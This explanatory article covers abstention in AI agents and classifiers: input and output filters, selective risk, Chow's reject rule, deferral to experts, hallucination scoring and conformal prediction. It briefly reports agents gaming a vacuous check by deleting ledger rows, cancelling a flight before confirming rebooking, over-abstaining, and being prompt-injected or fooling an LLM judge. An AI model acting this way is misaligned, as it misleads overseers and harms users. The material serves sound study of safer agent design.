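# Abstention in autonomous AI systems: rejecting unclear inputs and wrong outputs before they cause harm

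## What it means for an autonomous system to abstain

Abstention is an automated system's decision not to answer or act on a case because the case is unclear or the system's result is probably wrong. In 1970, researchers were already studying classifiers that could abstain (Hendrickx, Perini et al., *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, 2021). Abstention has become more important as language models have begun to work as agents, which pursue a goal over many steps by calling tools such as a code editor, a mail client or a payment service.

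### Where the two bouncers stand

Suppose a user files a one-line bug report that says "Export doesn't work properly any more." It doesn't include a file format, error message or version. A coding agent searches the code, finds an export function that mishandles accented letters, and assumes this is the problem. It writes a patch, which passes the existing tests because none of them covers the user's problem, and sends it to a developer with a confident description. But the user's problem was a date column missing from the export. The developer now has to review a patch for a different bug or, worse, accepts it and closes the report.

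*Is Your Automated Software Engineer Trustworthy?* (Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) proposes a filter, called a bouncer, at each end of this pipeline. The input bouncer reads the bug report and the unfixed code, and decides whether the agent should start. The output bouncer also reads the finished patch, and decides whether the user should get that patch. Neither is given the correct fix, which isn't available when a real bug is reported.

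BouncerBench tests how well language models can reject underspecified inputs and incorrect outputs, using strict definitions of both. An input is underspecified if it lacks the information that a developer or an AI agent would need to write a precise patch. An output is incorrect unless it resolves the report completely.

Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Abstain and Validate*, placed two similar filters with different inputs around a repair agent at Google. The filter before the agent receives only the bug's title, description and metadata. Access to the code might have required making the filter an agent too, which would have reduced the savings. The filter after the agent receives the bug, the patch and the results of any tests the agent ran. It also receives a "fix specification", a guideline for a correct fix that a language model writes from the bug report and the original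 source files. Before this second filter runs, ordinary build and regression checks remove patches with known faults.

The Google filter also screens inputs by a different criterion, the estimated probability P(b) that the agent will fix bug b. It lets the bug through only if P(b) ≥ τ, where τ is the threshold. A perfectly clear report of a fault spread over forty files would satisfy Mathews and Nagappan's definition but might well fail Google's test. Rewriting a report can fix vagueness, but it won't help with a bug that needs a better programmer.

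The output bouncer has more to go on, but there are two reasons not to rely on it alone. Rejecting an input avoids the entire run, and, as Mathews and Nagappan point out, nobody can reasonably judge an answer to a vague question. The patch for accented letters is a good patch for *some* export bug, and an output bouncer with only that one-line report to compare it with has little basis for rejecting it. Cambronero and colleagues saw this in practice when their input filter removed bugs for which the patch filter would otherwise have accepted a wrong patch.

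Mathews and Nagappan think abstention can apply to any autonomous system. In a program that reads chest X-rays, for example, an input bouncer rejects a scan too blurred to read, and an output bouncer withholds a diagnosis when the program's scores for two diseases nearly tie. Hendrickx and colleagues call the first situation novelty rejection and the second ambiguity rejection. Novelty rejection applies when a case is too unlike the training data, for instance because a sensor broke. Ambiguity rejection applies when the model cannot recover the right answer, sometimes because the available measurements do not determine it, in which case more training data will not help. A filter that runs before the predictor suits novelty rejection. It works with any predictor and saves computation, but it cannot use information about the predictor's mistakes, so ambiguity rejection usually requires a filter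 that uses the predictor's output.

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "give Sarah a bonus". A payroll tool might require an employee number, an amount and a reason. An input bouncer needs only that list of required fields to detect that the user hasn't specified which Sarah, how much or why. An output bouncer would check the completed payment instruction before the agent sends it, and might catch an amount ten times too large.

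### Four outcomes, coverage and selective risk

Any bouncer, at either end, can produce four outcomes.

| | The bouncer passes it | The bouncer rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear input or correct output | Rightly passed | Wrongful rejection |
| Unclear input or wrong output | Missed error | Rightly rejected |

A bouncer that rejects everything never misses an error and is of no use to anyone. An extreme case of over-abstention like this one shows why a single error rate cannot describe a bouncer. The usual description takes two numbers, which Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, define as follows. Coverage is the share of all cases that the system handles. Selective risk is the error rate among the cases that it handles. For n cases, let g be 1 if the bouncer passes a case and 0 if it rejects it, and let ℓ be 1 if the system's result is wrong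 and 0 if it is right. Then:

coverage = (sum of g) / n

selective risk = (sum of ℓ × g) / (sum of g)

In a hypothetical example, an output bouncer scores ten patches, six correct and four wrong, and rejects any that score below a threshold. The correct patches score 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.40. The wrong ones score 0.70, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10.

| Threshold | Rightly passed | Missed errors | Rightly rejected | Wrongful rejections | Coverage | Selective risk |
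|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.60 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 60% | 17% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 40% | 0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.75 catches the last missed error but also rejects one more correct patch. At a threshold of 1, the bouncer would reject all ten patches, and selective risk would be undefined because it would be zero divided by zero.

The improvement comes entirely from the ordering of the scores. If the bouncer had assigned them at random, rejecting patches would have lowered coverage and left the expected error rate at 40%. Geifman and El-Yaniv similarly observe that the scores need not be true probabilities, provided that they rank the cases well. A designer can either cap the selective risk and seek the highest coverage, or fix a minimum coverage and seek the lowest risk. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*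 (2024) states both options formally. In the example, a 20% cap on risk leads to the threshold of 0.60, and a minimum coverage of 40% leads to 0.75. Which target makes sense depends on how harmful errors and rejections are.

Wrongful rejections are harder to count when a system rejects inputs than when it rejects outputs, because a system that never started has produced nothing to check. Cambronero and colleagues got around this by running their repair agent on every human-reported bug in their test set, including those the filter would have rejected. Mathews and Nagappan relied on software developers who had read the reports and marked the vague ones. A company that only switches on an input filter has neither test runs on the rejected inputs nor developers' labels, so it will notice the errors that get through much more readily than the good work it has lost.

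### What can follow a rejection

An agent can keep working on a job after a rejection. Mathews and Nagappan suggest sending a vague report for refinement or clarification, and a bad patch to an automated repair step. For the export bug, one question ("Which format, and what is missing from the file?") would probably have been enough. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want the agent to name exactly what is missing and restate what it will do once it has the answer. If the agent says only "I need more information", the user has to work out what to provide.

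An agent can fill some gaps in its information without asking a person. It can make a bounded check, which is one limited step such as rereading a server's status, and then either continue or pass the case on. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes gaps that an agent can close by research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. For example, an agent can look up a company's nightly limit for hotels, but it has to ask the traveller whether they would rather pay the difference or change hotels.

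Retry and repair suit rejected outputs, but each new attempt is another chance for a wrong result to get through. Suppose a bouncer misses one wrong patch in five, and its chances of catching each patch are independent. If the agent makes three wrong attempts, at least one gets through about half the time (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49). A limit on retries is therefore part of the bouncer's design.

When neither a question nor a check resolves the case, the system hands it to a person or another system. According to Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, a useful hand-over includes what the agent attempted, which condition it could not meet and what the person has to decide. If nobody can take over in time, the system makes a safe stop, leaving things in a state that does no harm while it waits. For a travel agent, that means keeping the existing booking, and for a driverless car it may mean pulling over.

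*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as abstaining only if it ends with an explicit refusal or a request for clarification. Stopping silently partway through a task does not count, and neither does taking the risky action while expressing doubts about it. An agent may still finish the safe parts of a task and decline only the step in question.

Deployed agents already stop for a mix of these reasons. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on half a million completed turns of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Of the agent's stops, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, 12% to ask for missing credentials or access, and 11% to get approval before acting. Claude itself classified the stops. The figures do not measure how many stops were needed, and Anthropic acknowledges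 that some of the questions may have been unnecessary.

### Why an agent's error differs from a chatbot's

A user can discard a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent's mistake may already have changed something. Liu and colleagues describe a user asking agents to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure. Several models cancelled first and only then found that they could not rebook, leaving the user with no flight. The agents reported the problem, but too late to be of much help.

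Later steps also build on earlier ones. An agent that assumes at step two that it has the right customer record will read, edit and send things on that basis until something contradicts it. Errors add up even when the steps don't depend on each other. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors and no chance to correct them, completes ten steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian add that the agent usually leaves no record of the assumption it made, so nobody had a chance to object.

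An agent needs an output bouncer before each commit action, meaning each tool call that changes something in the world, such as a payment or a deletion. A single output bouncer at the end of the task comes too late. An input bouncer cannot replace these checks, because some problems surface only during the work. For example, "Clean up my temp folder" seems clear until the agent opens the folder and finds files marked as critical and not to be deleted.

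Such checks need not slow everything down. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents running on its models, Anthropic classed only 0.8% as apparently irreversible. That is still about 8,000 calls, and Anthropic classified each call in isolation, so it could have missed harm that builds up over a series of harmless-looking steps. Still, the low percentage suggests that a system could apply strict checks to a small number of actions and leave the rest alone.

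### Abstention and the refusal of harmful requests

Some authors use the word more broadly. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention in language models, list three grounds for abstaining: the query cannot be answered, the model is not confident enough in its response, or the query or response conflicts with human values. They give each ground a score between 0 and 1, and the system abstains completely if any score is 0. Under this scheme, declining to explain how to build a weapon and declining to guess which Sarah gets the bonus both count as abstention.

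Abstention and safety refusal can use similar machinery, such as a classifier, a score and a threshold, but they address different problems. A request for working malware can be entirely clear, and the resulting code may run perfectly, so it would pass checks for unclear inputs and wrong outputs even though the system should not supply it. The bonus request is legitimate but cannot be carried out until the system asks a clarifying question, which would not help with the malware request. Test results for refusal also do not carry over to abstention. Liu and colleagues point out that safety benchmarks measuring refusal of openly malicious goals do not examine whether an agent will abandon a well-meant task that has gone wrong midway.

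Filters against malicious content deal with a separate issue. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent has to process, such as an email that tells it to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. The hidden instruction is unacceptable because of its source, even though it is clear and the agent could follow it correctly. Anthropic treats prompt injection as a security problem with its own layers of defence.

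Some cases are near the border. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want an agent to pause at what they call an authority gap, when the next step would make a commitment or a major change that the user has not explicitly approved, such as deleting a database while tidying a server. The agent in this case doesn't know what the user wants, though the problem can look like one of permission. A plain "yes, delete it" from someone entitled to decide would tell the agent what it needs to know, whereas no such answer would make the malware request acceptable.

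## When rejecting a case is worth its cost

The threshold for rejecting a case should depend on how much worse a mistake is than a rejection. Chow (1957) worked this out for character-recognition machines by giving a weight to each error, rejection and correct reading and looking for the rule with the lowest expected loss. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described how errors and rejections trade off under the best such rule.

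### Chow's rule

Suppose an error costs 1, a rejection costs c and a correct result costs nothing. Let p be the probability that the system's best answer is right. Acting on that answer has an expected cost of 1 − p. Rejecting the case costs c, whether or not the answer was right. Acting is therefore at least as cheap when 1 − p ≤ c, or

p ≥ 1 − c

Under Chow's rule, if a rejection is a fifth as bad as an error, the system should act only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. With two possible answers, the more likely one has a probability of at least 50%, so a system has no reason to reject anything if a rejection is at least half as bad as an error.

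The system can follow the rule without an exact value of p. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when c = 0.2, it makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above the threshold of 0.8. Among the cases the rule rejects, those closest to the threshold are the most likely to be right. A case at the threshold has a one in five chance of being wrong, so rejecting 100 such cases would avoid about 20 errors and discard about 80 good results.

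Most tasks also bring some benefit when they go well. Let B be the benefit of a right result, L the loss from a wrong one and r the cost of handing the case over. Acting is worth pB − (1 − p)L on average, and handing over is worth −r. Acting is at least as good when pB − (1 − p)L ≥ −r. Collecting the terms in p gives p(B + L) ≥ L − r, and so

p ≥ (L − r)/(B + L)

Setting B = 0, L = 1 and r = c gives Chow's rule back.

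Now let B and r both be 1. A wrong draft of a report might mean a loss of 9, because someone has to find the mistake and redo the work. The threshold for drafting is then (9 − 1)/(1 + 9) = 0.80. Deleting the wrong database might mean a loss of 99, so the threshold for deletion is 98/100 = 0.98. An agent that is 90% likely to be right should write the draft but hand over the deletion, because deleting would lose 9 on average (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 99) and handing over would lose 1. A single threshold would not suit both jobs, since at 0.80 the agent would carry out deletions with up to a 20% chance of being wrong, and at 0.98 it would hand over many drafts worth writing. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) accordingly writes Chow's rule with a rejection cost c(x) that can differ for every case x.

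The threshold also depends on r, the harm done by handing over a case. With L = 9 and B = 1, raising r from 1 to 5 lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.40. If handing over does as much harm as a mistake (r = L), the threshold is zero and the system should always act.

The rule has two practical weaknesses. First, someone has to put a number on the costs, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls difficult in some applications. This is one reason designers may prefer to cap the selective risk and accept whatever coverage results. Second, the rule depends on p being accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. If the deletion agent reports 98% confidence but is right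 only 90% of the time, it will satisfy the rule and still lose an average of 9 per deletion.

### Handing a case to someone who may also be wrong

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to a rejection, regardless of what happens to the case next. Usually somebody else has to decide it, and that person will be better at some cases than at others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, imagine a program that screens for melanoma and does badly on a type without pigment. If the program rejects cases based only on its own confidence, it will pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the patient would be better off with the program's uncertain answer.

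Madras and colleagues propose learning to defer as an alternative to ordinary rejection. The system learns when to hand over a case, partly from records of the receiver's decisions. They prove that ordinary rejection is the special case of learning to defer in which the receiver does equally well on every input.

Let q be the receiver's chance of being right on the case, and k the cost of the hand-over itself, such as the receiver's time. If an error costs 1, acting has an expected cost of 1 − p and handing over has an expected cost of 1 − q + k. Handing over is cheaper when

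q − p > k

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, without a hand-over cost, the system should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right. They note that the analysis extends easily to a cost that varies by case. If the system is right 70% of the time on some kind of case and a person is right 90% of the time, the system should hand the case over provided that doing so costs less than 0.2. If the system is right 60% of the time and the person 55%, the system should keep the case even if handing it over costs nothing.

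With benefits and losses included, the condition becomes q − p > k/(B + L). With k = 1, the receiver's chance of being right has to exceed the agent's by more than 10 percentage points for the draft and by more than one point for the deletion. The r in the earlier formula has to cover both the cost of the hand-over and the result of the receiver's decision. Higher stakes reduce the advantage needed to justify a hand-over, but they never justify handing a case to someone less likely than the agent to get it right.

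Training a system together with its hand-over rule can work better than training it alone, estimating p and q afterwards, and sending each case to the system or the expert, whichever has the higher estimate. Mozannar and Sontag construct an example with two groups of data, a system that can only separate classes with a straight line, and a human expert who judges the larger group perfectly. If the system is trained alone, it fits the line with the lowest average error over both groups, which probably won't separate the classes in either. Joint training lets it disregard its errors on the larger group, fit the smaller one well, and leave the rest to the expert.

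All this requires data on how the receiver decides. Madras and colleagues had to use partly synthetic data because real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate. Also, q should be the receiver's accuracy on the cases it is handed, which may be harder than average. The receiver can also be biased. If a doctor's decisions are skewed against one group of patients, Madras and colleagues would have a less biased system hand over fewer of that group's cases.

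### How much of the released work is right

The rules so far deal with one case at a time. A developer who receives an agent's patches will also want to know how many of them are right. That depends on three numbers:

- π, the share of outputs that are right before the bouncer sees them
- s, the share of wrong outputs that the bouncer catches
- f, the share of correct outputs that it wrongly rejects

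Correct outputs that get through make up π(1 − f) of the total. Wrong ones that get through make up (1 − π)(1 − s). So the share of released outputs that are right is

π(1 − f) / [π(1 − f) + (1 − π)(1 − s)]

If an agent writes 100 patches, 40 of them correct, a bouncer that catches 60% of wrong patches (s = 0.6) and rejects 15% of correct ones (f = 0.15) will release 34 correct patches and 24 wrong ones. About 59% of the released patches are correct, up from 40%, but the developer still can't merge them unread. To reach 95% with the same f, the bouncer would have to catch about 97% of the wrong patches, letting through fewer than two of the 60.

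Improving the agent can raise the share of released patches that are correct as much as improving the bouncer can. If 90 of the 100 patches had been correct, the same mediocre bouncer would have released 76.5 correct patches and 4 wrong ones on average, so about 95% of the released patches would have been correct. A bouncer's error rates alone are therefore not enough to judge whether its output is safe to use.

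If a second bouncer has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, it passes 85% of the 34 correct patches and 40% of the 24 wrong ones, leaving 28.9 and 9.6. The share of passed patches that are correct rises to about 75%. Getting that share past 95% would take five such bouncers in total, and together they would reject more than half of the original correct patches.

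If the second bouncer makes the same mistakes as the first, it passes the same patches and the share stays at 59%. Real pairs are likely to fall somewhere between. Two copies of one model could easily misunderstand a misleading bug report in the same way. The useful measure is the second bouncer's catch rate on wrong outputs that the first has passed, because its catch rate on all wrong outputs can be just as high when it adds nothing.

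### Requiring two checks to agree

In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) prove a result about combined checks that holds however correlated the checks' errors are. They study agent harnesses, the software that runs an agent and decides when its work is finished. Their own harness uses deterministic checks, which are fixed programs that apply a definite test to the output. Some requirements are hard to capture in a program. Their check for readable prose, for example, computes whether sentences average 25 words or fewer, which they admit is only a proxy. A designer may therefore want to add a language model as a judge.

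If an output must pass both the deterministic check and the judge, adding the judge cannot increase missed errors, because any wrong output that passes both would also have passed the check alone. Wrongful rejections can rise but cannot fall, because the check still rejects every correct output it rejected before, and the judge may reject others. Both results hold however accurate the judge is.

Accepting an output that passes either check has the opposite effect. Missed errors can rise, and anyone who fools the judge can bypass the deterministic check. Bhardwaj and colleagues built their software to disallow this combination. Requiring an output to pass both checks also limits what an attacker can gain by prompt injection. Hidden text that makes the judge accept a bad output has no effect on the deterministic check, although text that makes the judge reject everything could still delay the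 work.

The theorem concerns the share of wrong outputs that get through, not the share of released outputs that are wrong. Suppose the second bouncer in the patch example catches none of the 24 remaining wrong patches but rejects 15% of the 34 correct ones. Missed errors stay at 24, consistent with the theorem, but the share of released patches that are correct drops from 59% to 55%. Retries can also replace a correct patch with a wrong one. If the judge rejects a correct patch, the agent's next attempt may be wrong and pass both checks, whereas the deterministic check alone would have released the correct patch.

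Bhardwaj and colleagues also warn about vacuous checks, which pass when the thing they should examine is absent. In one of their tasks, an agent had to repair a set of accounts. The check required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting every transaction. The instructions forbade deleting rows, but nothing enforced that rule.

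Another check was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It searched the document for citations to the law reports named in a reference file and looked up each one it found. The search missed any invented case cited to a report that wasn't in the file, so the check found no invalid citations and passed the document. It was therefore worst at catching the fabrications that least resembled citations to real reports.

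Reviewers had missed such faults because each line of the check was correct. Bhardwaj and colleagues count 47 defects across a catalogue of tasks that had already shipped. In 34 of them, a check accepted defective work, and 14 of those 34 still did so after a partial repair. The remedy is to check first that the material exists and, where possible, that there is enough of it. The accounts task now has a list of the original transactions and fails if any is missing. Setting such a minimum too high would reject legitimate work.

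A value of s measured on familiar errors may not hold for new ones. The repaired checks caught all 209 deliberately damaged outputs in the test set, but when Bhardwaj and colleagues then damaged outputs in new ways, the checks missed 23.3% of them. For the agent with 40 correct patches in 100, and assuming no wrongful rejections, that miss rate would lower the share of released patches that are correct from 100% to about 74%.

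### Scoring that rewards guessing

A separate filter for wrong outputs has less to catch if the model itself abstains when it should. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of scoring models discourages abstaining. The paper is about hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model presents as fact.

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination in two stages. A model first learns from a large body of text. Some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the ones it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, they expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead. But developers also want good results on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer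 and zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know".

Under that scoring, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and abstaining earns none. Even guessing a birthday at random, with one chance in 365 of being right, scores better on average than abstaining. In Chow's terms, the threshold is zero because a rejection is scored the same as an error. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the correct answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining, including SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's software patches pass a set of tests.

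In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of factual knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the test subjects correctly. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more often. Counting only right answers would rank the models equally. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, Llama would score about +9 per hundred questions and Gemma about −20.

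Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know". Answering then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p > t. This is the general threshold formula with B = 1, r = 0 and L = t/(1 − t). A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, 0.75 means a penalty of 3 (the paper misprints it as 2), and 0.9 means a penalty of 9. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the equivalent threshold for any three scores: the score for abstaining minus the score for a wrong answer, divided by the score for a right answer minus the score for a wrong one.

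The proposal also recommends that the question state the threshold. Otherwise, a model can't match its caution to the penalty, and no single model, short of a perfect one, will do best at every penalty. It also recommends adding the scoring to the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test does little good if developers can still move their models up the better-known leaderboards by having them guess.

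### Objections to the scoring argument

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the diagnosis. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, continues text according to statistical patterns and has no way to detect that it lacks a fact. Better incentives might change how often it outputs "I don't know", but it still couldn't detect when that answer was appropriate. They favour an external module that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and forces an abstention if the claim fails. In their experiments, this module abstained with perfect precision.

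OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, says hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. There is also evidence that some models have usable information about what they know and act on it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that a rise of 0.1 in GPT-4o's calibrated confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of question difficulty or the other predictors in the analysis. An external check is still useful, since an imperfect confidence signal leaves errors to catch. But a fact store can confirm only what it contains, and perfect precision doesn't show how many correct answers outside the store the module would block.

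A more practical objection is that models may not respond to a stated penalty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering as the penalty rose, even when abstaining would have scored better. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave short factual questions to twelve versions of small open models and found that the wording of the instruction affected abstention far more than the stated threshold did. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

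Larger models do somewhat better. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models for the *Nature* version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). According to Moon, all four abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 each still scored lower than it would have by always abstaining.

These results weaken the idea that stating a threshold in the prompt is enough. They do less damage to the claim about incentives, because developers had presumably trained these models under the old scoring. Training on stated thresholds has had mixed results. One attempt failed to make a model behave differently at different targets, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), by other researchers, presents a method that teaches a model to adjust its abstentions to a target in the prompt. Moon trained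 one model at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3. Asking it to reply in a few words raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to more than 90%.

Another option is to apply the threshold outside the model, as an output bouncer does. When Moon did this with a recalibrated estimate of the chance that each answer was right, coverage fell from 46% at a threshold of 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. The estimate did not always carry over to new questions. After calibration on one set of trivia questions, an external threshold of 0.75 scored worse on another set than abstaining every time.

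The evidence for the causal claim also has a gap. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as contributors to hallucination, but do not separate the two empirically. Their proof shows that the usual scoring rewards guessing, but not how many of a model's hallucinations would disappear if the scoring changed.

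Penalties could also make models abstain too often. In *KGHaluBench*, GPT-oss-20B declined to answer 56% of the questions, and GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half. A stated penalty at least discourages this, because a model that abstains at 95% confidence when the threshold is 0.75 gives up points. Choosing the threshold is harder. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, which varies with the task and the user, but they settle for somewhat arbitrary values. Even if a model learned to follow a stated threshold, someone would still have to set it for each task, for example at 0.98 for a deletion and 0.80 for a draft.

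Their scoring also assumes that the question is clear. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. Nothing in the prompt makes that answer wrong, so it falls outside their definition of an error. Unless the grader knows which kind of phone the user meant, a penalty for wrong answers gives the model little reason to ask.

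## Statistical guarantees on the errors that get through

Chow's rule gives the right threshold only if the system's stated probabilities are accurate. A designer who doubts them can test a threshold on cases with known answers. If the system gets few enough of the cases above the threshold wrong, the designer can calculate a limit on the error rate for new cases of the same kind.

### Testing a threshold on held-out cases

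El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, worked out how many cases a classifier would have to reject to make no errors at all. They assumed that one of the rules the classifier could learn labels every case correctly. If the classifier has finitely many rules to choose from, it can keep all those that fit its training data and reject any case on which they disagree. The correct rule is among those it kept, so whenever they all agree, they are right. With enough training data, the classifier rejects very few cases.

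If there are infinitely many possible rules, a classifier that must never err can be forced to reject every input. For some data, this happens even when the rules are only the straight lines that could separate two classes. Practical methods therefore tolerate a small error rate and a small probability δ that the guarantee does not hold.

Geifman and El-Yaniv apply this to a neural network that someone has already trained. The user chooses δ and a target for the selective risk, and the procedure then runs as follows:

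1. Run the network on labelled cases that played no part in its training, and sort them by confidence score.
2. Pick a candidate threshold and count the errors among the cases above it.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate from that count.
4. If the bound is below the target, try a lower threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise, try a higher one.

For k errors among m accepted cases, the bound is the value of b that solves

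sum over j from 0 to k of C(m, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of m. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate were b. With no errors at all, the equation shrinks to (1 − b)^m = δ.

Suppose a team sets its output bouncer's threshold in advance and wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted patches are wrong. If the true rate were 1%, the chance that m accepted patches were all correct would be 0.99^m, which drops below 5% at m = 299. The team needs about 300 accepted patches with no errors, or 473 with one error. For a limit of 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 with no errors. If the bouncer accepts 40% of patches, the agent has to write about 750 to get 300 accepted.

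The team has to fix the threshold in advance because trying more thresholds makes it more likely that one will look good by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv allow for a search over several thresholds by dividing δ among its steps. With 5,000 labelled cases, the search takes 13 steps, and the number of error-free cases needed rises from 300 to about 550.

They tested the method on image recognition with δ = 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes, they set a target error rate of 1%. The network accepted 79% of the test pictures and misclassified 0.9% of those. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it accepted only 21%, even with a looser target of 2%. The guarantee was equally reliable in both cases, but the network was much worse at the second task and had to reject most of the pictures.

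A stricter threshold does not always lower the selective risk. Among the ten patches in the earlier example, raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.70 rejects a correct patch that scored 0.65 but keeps a wrong one that scored 0.70, so the selective risk rises from one in six to one in five. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, point out that the search may therefore end without meeting its target. The bound calculated for the final threshold still holds, so the user should check that bound instead of assuming that the search succeeded.

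### Conformal prediction and a robot that asks

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it to build KnowNo, a planner for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. In one example, a robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter.

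A language model proposes four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1. KnowNo then needs a cut-off, which it gets from calibration data, meaning past scenarios for which somebody has marked the right option:

1. For each of N calibration scenarios, compute a score of 1 minus the confidence that the model gave to the right option.
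2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the failure rate that the user will tolerate. Call this score q.
3. In a new scenario, keep every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q.

If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

With 19 calibration scenarios and a tolerated failure rate of 10%, KnowNo uses the 18th-lowest score, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.7, it keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.3. If the confidence is 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one, both options remain and the robot asks for help. If the values are 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl remains, and the robot puts it in the microwave.

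The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has at least an 18 in 20 chance of being no higher than the 18th calibration score, in which case the right option is in the set. The argument doesn't require the model's confidence to be accurate.

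This 90% is an average over all possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set could do worse. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios and a slightly stricter cut-off so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of possible sets. Labelling the 400 scenarios took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks.

The simulations ran 200 trials of each method on each of three kinds of ambiguous instruction, with a target success rate of 85%. KnowNo came closest to the target overall. Tests on real robots compared KnowNo with a simpler method, which adds up the model's raw confidences until they pass a chosen total. The simpler method was tuned to choose the right plan as often as KnowNo, so that the comparison would show how much help each needed.

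| Robot task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Summed confidence | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| | Summed confidence | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met the target for plans in both settings and asked for less help. In the kitchen, though, the robot completed only 76% of its tasks, because the guarantee doesn't cover failures to physically carry out what the robot chooses. The guarantee also holds only if the person always gives the right answer.

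A worse model leads to more requests for help, but the guarantee still holds. Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E regardless of what they contained. The plans still met the 85% target, but the rate of asking for help rose from 67% to 86%.

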